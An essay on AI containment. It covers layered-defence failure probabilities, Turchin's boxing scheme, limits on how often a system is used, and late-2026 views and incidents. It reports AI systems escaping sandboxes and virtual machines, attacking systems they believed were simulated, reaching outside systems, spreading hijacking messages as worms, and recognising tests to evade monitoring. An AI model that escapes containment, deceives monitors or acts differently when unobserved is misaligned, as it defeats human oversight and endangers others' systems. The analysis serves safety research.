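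Developers hope to get very low failure rates by combining several layers of containment. If four independent layers each fail 10 percent of the time, all four fail together 0.01 percent of the time (0.1⁴). If there is also a 2 percent chance of a single flaw that defeats all four, the total failure rate rises to about 2 percent (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001), which is about 200 times as high.

A fifth layer of the same quality would only lower the total from 2.01 to 2.001 percent, while halving the chance of the common flaw would roughly halve the total. Engineers who already have several layers should therefore look for anything the layers share, such as a kernel, an administrator's account, a package service or a manager who can order staff to switch everything off.

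The AI's skill can also act as a common flaw. Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of being a weak hacker, which gets past each layer 1 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance of being a strong one, which gets past each layer 91 percent of the time. Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is 0.1 × 0.91⁴, or about 6.9 percent, almost 700 times the figure for independent layers. Turchin notes that Yudkowsky has objected to multiplying small probabilities like this in another context, and suggests a similar reason against it here, that an agent good enough at reaching its goals will get through every stage or find a route that avoids them all.

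### A box modelled on a nuclear power station

Turchin, who researches global catastrophic risks, collected more than 50 ideas for containing an AI and arranged them like the safety systems of a nuclear power station. The operators of a power station want a steady chain reaction that never runs away, and Turchin thinks the people containing an AI should similarly let it work at a useful level but stop it from improving itself without limit.

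| Level of defence | In a nuclear power station | In Turchin's AI box |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Physical properties that keep the chain reaction from running away | Goals and internal design that make the AI stop or report an error when something goes wrong |
| Early shutdown | Emergency rods that drop when detectors register too many neutrons | Monitors that stop the AI when it starts to turn against its owners or improve itself |
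| Isolation | A concrete building around the reactor | The box itself, with limits on connections, outputs and access |
| Outside measures | Distance from large cities, an exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Last attempts to stop an escaped AI, for instance with a second AI |

The box is only the third level. An AI that is already trying to break out has got past the two levels that matter most, and Turchin gives the box about a 10 percent chance of stopping it. In the example of a model with a 5 percent chance of attempting a disaster, a box that weak would lower the risk only to 4.5 percent.

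The second level relies on catching what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, the moment when an AI begins to work against its owners. An AI can't hide its thoughts until it has thought of hiding them, so a monitor should have a short time, perhaps only a millisecond, to read the plan. In 2021 the obstacle was that neural networks had no readable train of thought. The written reasoning of current models makes the idea more practical, but some dangerous behaviour, such as Claude Mythos 5's attack on systems it took to be simulated, involves no decision to betray anyone.

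Turchin hopes that many weak measures can add up to a strong one. If each of 30 measures fails 90 percent of the time, the chance that they all fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. This assumes that the measures fail independently, which is least likely against a very capable AI. Turchin accepts that the complete system might contain an AI of about human level but not a superintelligence, so it would have to keep the AI from becoming superintelligent.

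The most distinctive part of the proposal is a limit on how often people use a powerful system. A self-driving car has to make a safe decision every second, so a limit of one fatal accident in a million hours allows only one fatal mistake in 3.6 billion decisions. Someone who wants an AI's help with ageing or space travel might need only 1,000 answers. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 1,000 safely is 90 percent. Turchin calls each use an "AI-tick" and wants people to save them for problems that weaker systems can't solve. For example, they could ask the powerful AI once for a specialised program that searches for drugs, then run that program as often as they like.

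The limit helps only if the AI isn't too capable. Turchin guesses that a system equal to about ten people working together could be both useful and safe, while one equal to more than 1,000 could break most of the defences. A far more intelligent system would be unsafe to use even once. Turchin says the figure of ten is an intuition, based on how many people one boss usually manages.

Companies currently do almost the reverse of this proposal, since they make money by running their models as often as possible. Any count of uses would also have to include training, because a model goes through an enormous number of runs before anyone asks it a useful question, and OpenAI's agents first got out of their test environments during training. The specialised drug-search program would also have to leave the box, so people would need to check it before running it. The proposal fits best when a developer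 has a very capable unreleased model, a few important problems for it, and weaker models that can do everything else.

### Objections and replies

The usual objection to boxing is that people want the AI's answers, and an answer can do harm after it leaves the box. Turchin concluded that a very well isolated AI would be useful only for some abstract mathematics. That limit is less severe than it seemed in 2021, because Claude's machine-checked proofs about everyday software libraries have since shown how useful such work can be. The objection is much stronger for answers that people can't check before they act on them, such as advice on military strategy.

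The objection is even stronger for agents, whose useful output is their actions. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. In its example, an agent's permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. A sandbox that allowed access to the service would have left other customers' reservations unprotected. The reply is to give the agent narrower permissions as well as a box, but someone then has to anticipate what it might do with each permission.

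Competition is a more serious problem, as Turchin acknowledges, because developers with looser boxes may get ahead. Turchin also estimates that the full system might take years of work by hundreds or even thousands of people, cost billions of dollars, and could be out of date as soon as it was finished.

Some containment makes an AI agent more useful. Anthropic offers a container for Claude Code in which the agent can run unattended, without asking for approval before each action, and the container's tight limits make this acceptable. Stronger measures, such as keeping agents off the internet, mostly slow the work. Developers are unlikely to keep those up for long unless their competitors have to do the same, through regulation or some shared project. Turchin mentions a suggestion that countries build advanced AI together, as European countries built the physics laboratory CERN. Competition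 may lead developers to weaken their boxes, but it isn't a good reason to do so, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make a developer's own model any safer to release.

A model may also behave well in the box for months and then differently outside it, because it had recognised the box or because it meets opportunities it never had inside. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, base much of their argument on a version of this problem. They say developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods have to work the first time they are used on one strong enough to do so.

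This is a good argument against using an AI's good behavior inside a box as a reason to let it out, but not against a box that stays in place. Developers can also relax restrictions gradually and watch what the model does after each change. That should work for most kinds of access, because developers can withdraw them. It can't work for a step that gives an AI power nobody could take back, because developers can't safely test that step first.

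Turchin suggests nesting several simulated worlds inside one another, so that an AI that escaped from one could never be sure it had reached the real world and might keep behaving well in case people were watching. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against relying on this, because Mythos 5 became more willing to attack when it thought the internet was simulated. Doubt about whether the world is real restrains an AI that fears being shut down, but it can encourage an AI to misbehave if it thinks its actions will have no real consequences.

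A box could also make its owners careless. Turchin compares this to people who ride faster because they are wearing a helmet. Researchers disagree about how large that effect is, but it could outweigh the protection a box gives. Suppose a box makes a failure one-tenth as likely in each run. Reassured, the company does five times as many runs and gives the model access that would let a failure do four times as much damage. The expected harm is then 5 × 4 ÷ 10, or twice what it was without the box.

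The company might still be right to do this, since the extra runs presumably produce something of value, but deciding without the calculation would be a mistake. One safeguard is to ask, before granting each new kind of access, what would happen if the box failed that day, and to refuse access if the outcome would be unacceptable. This works only if the people who approve access don't also have a deadline to meet.

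### Where people stand in late 2026

Security specialists have become more doubtful about standard sandboxes. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits who tested whether GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape a virtual machine. The model succeeded so often that the researcher considered the question settled and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". SandboxEscapeBench did not test virtual machines, so this result fills an important gap. The researcher blamed the large amount of software that an ordinary virtual machine exposes to attack, which suggests that a stripped-down one would be more secure.

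In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) sets out to assess other people's arguments about AI safety. He reviews the year's incidents and adds that they were still happening in late September. OpenAI had already announced its new isolation rules by then, but it paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent contacted an outside chatbot.

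Green worries that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another, as OpenAI's did through the shared package service. Green calls this "the two halves of a worm" (quoted in Willison, 2026), a worm being a program that spreads itself between computers. One half is a message that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the message on. The same could happen among people's personal assistants through email, shared documents and chat services. OpenAI's researchers have shown in experiments that models will pass on such messages, though Green had not seen it happen in ordinary use.

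A worm keeps growing only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. At the 0.1 percent success rate for single attempts on Claude Opus 4.7, an agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others. At the success rate for 100 attempts, about 20 would be enough. These figures are only a rough guide to the danger because they come from a benchmark and one fairly resistant model. Still, a worm could spread even if every sandbox worked as designed, because these agents are meant to read and send messages. The obvious defence is to isolate groups of agents from each other, which is practical in a laboratory but much less so for assistants whose owners want them to answer email.

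Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, even in a better box, and want governments to agree to stop its development. According to Turchin, Yudkowsky has often stressed that people who need the box have probably failed already. Someone can accept this about superintelligence and still want strong boxes around today's models. The main disagreement is over whether contained, weaker systems can help people prepare for stronger ones or will mostly help developers reach superintelligence sooner.

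Suleyman, who was running Microsoft's AI division by then, said publicly in early 2026 that containment should come first. He argued that developers confuse it with alignment, the effort to give an AI good goals, and that nobody can steer a system they can't control. He had earlier used "containment" to mean society's power over a technology, and this newer use is closer to AI boxing. Putting containment first makes sense for systems that people know how to contain, but for a superintelligence it depends on a box that Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone can build.

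Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a similar position in October, calling for "contained systems whose behavior we can observe, limits we can test" (quoted in Sabin, 2026, *Forget the sandbox*). Sabin reports that the security industry is looking beyond traditional sandboxes because agents keep finding ways around them.

The companies that build the most capable models rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause serious harm. They combine boxes with training, filters and monitoring of models they don't fully trust. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the same structure. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent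 a catastrophe in most other cases. Those safeguards include sandboxing, security for the weights, reviews of code changes and filters that block harmful actions.

Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against undetected misalignment that affects everything a model does, which is where it would need them most. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm in that case, compared with "likely" for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations. The evidence about both abilities and goals comes largely from tests, so a model that recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour could undermine Anthropic's claims about both. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

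Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the rating in February had been "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

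The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples found only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, it may not stay low as they improve. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of their box and into another company's systems, and no catastrophe followed. On METR's reasoning, that would be better evidence of the limits of such models so far than of the strength of the boxes. As models become more capable, safety will depend more on the box, and the models will also be better at breaking it. Anthropic's report covers the period up to mid-July, and the company has released more capable models since then, so neither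 its rating nor METR's agreement automatically extends to them.
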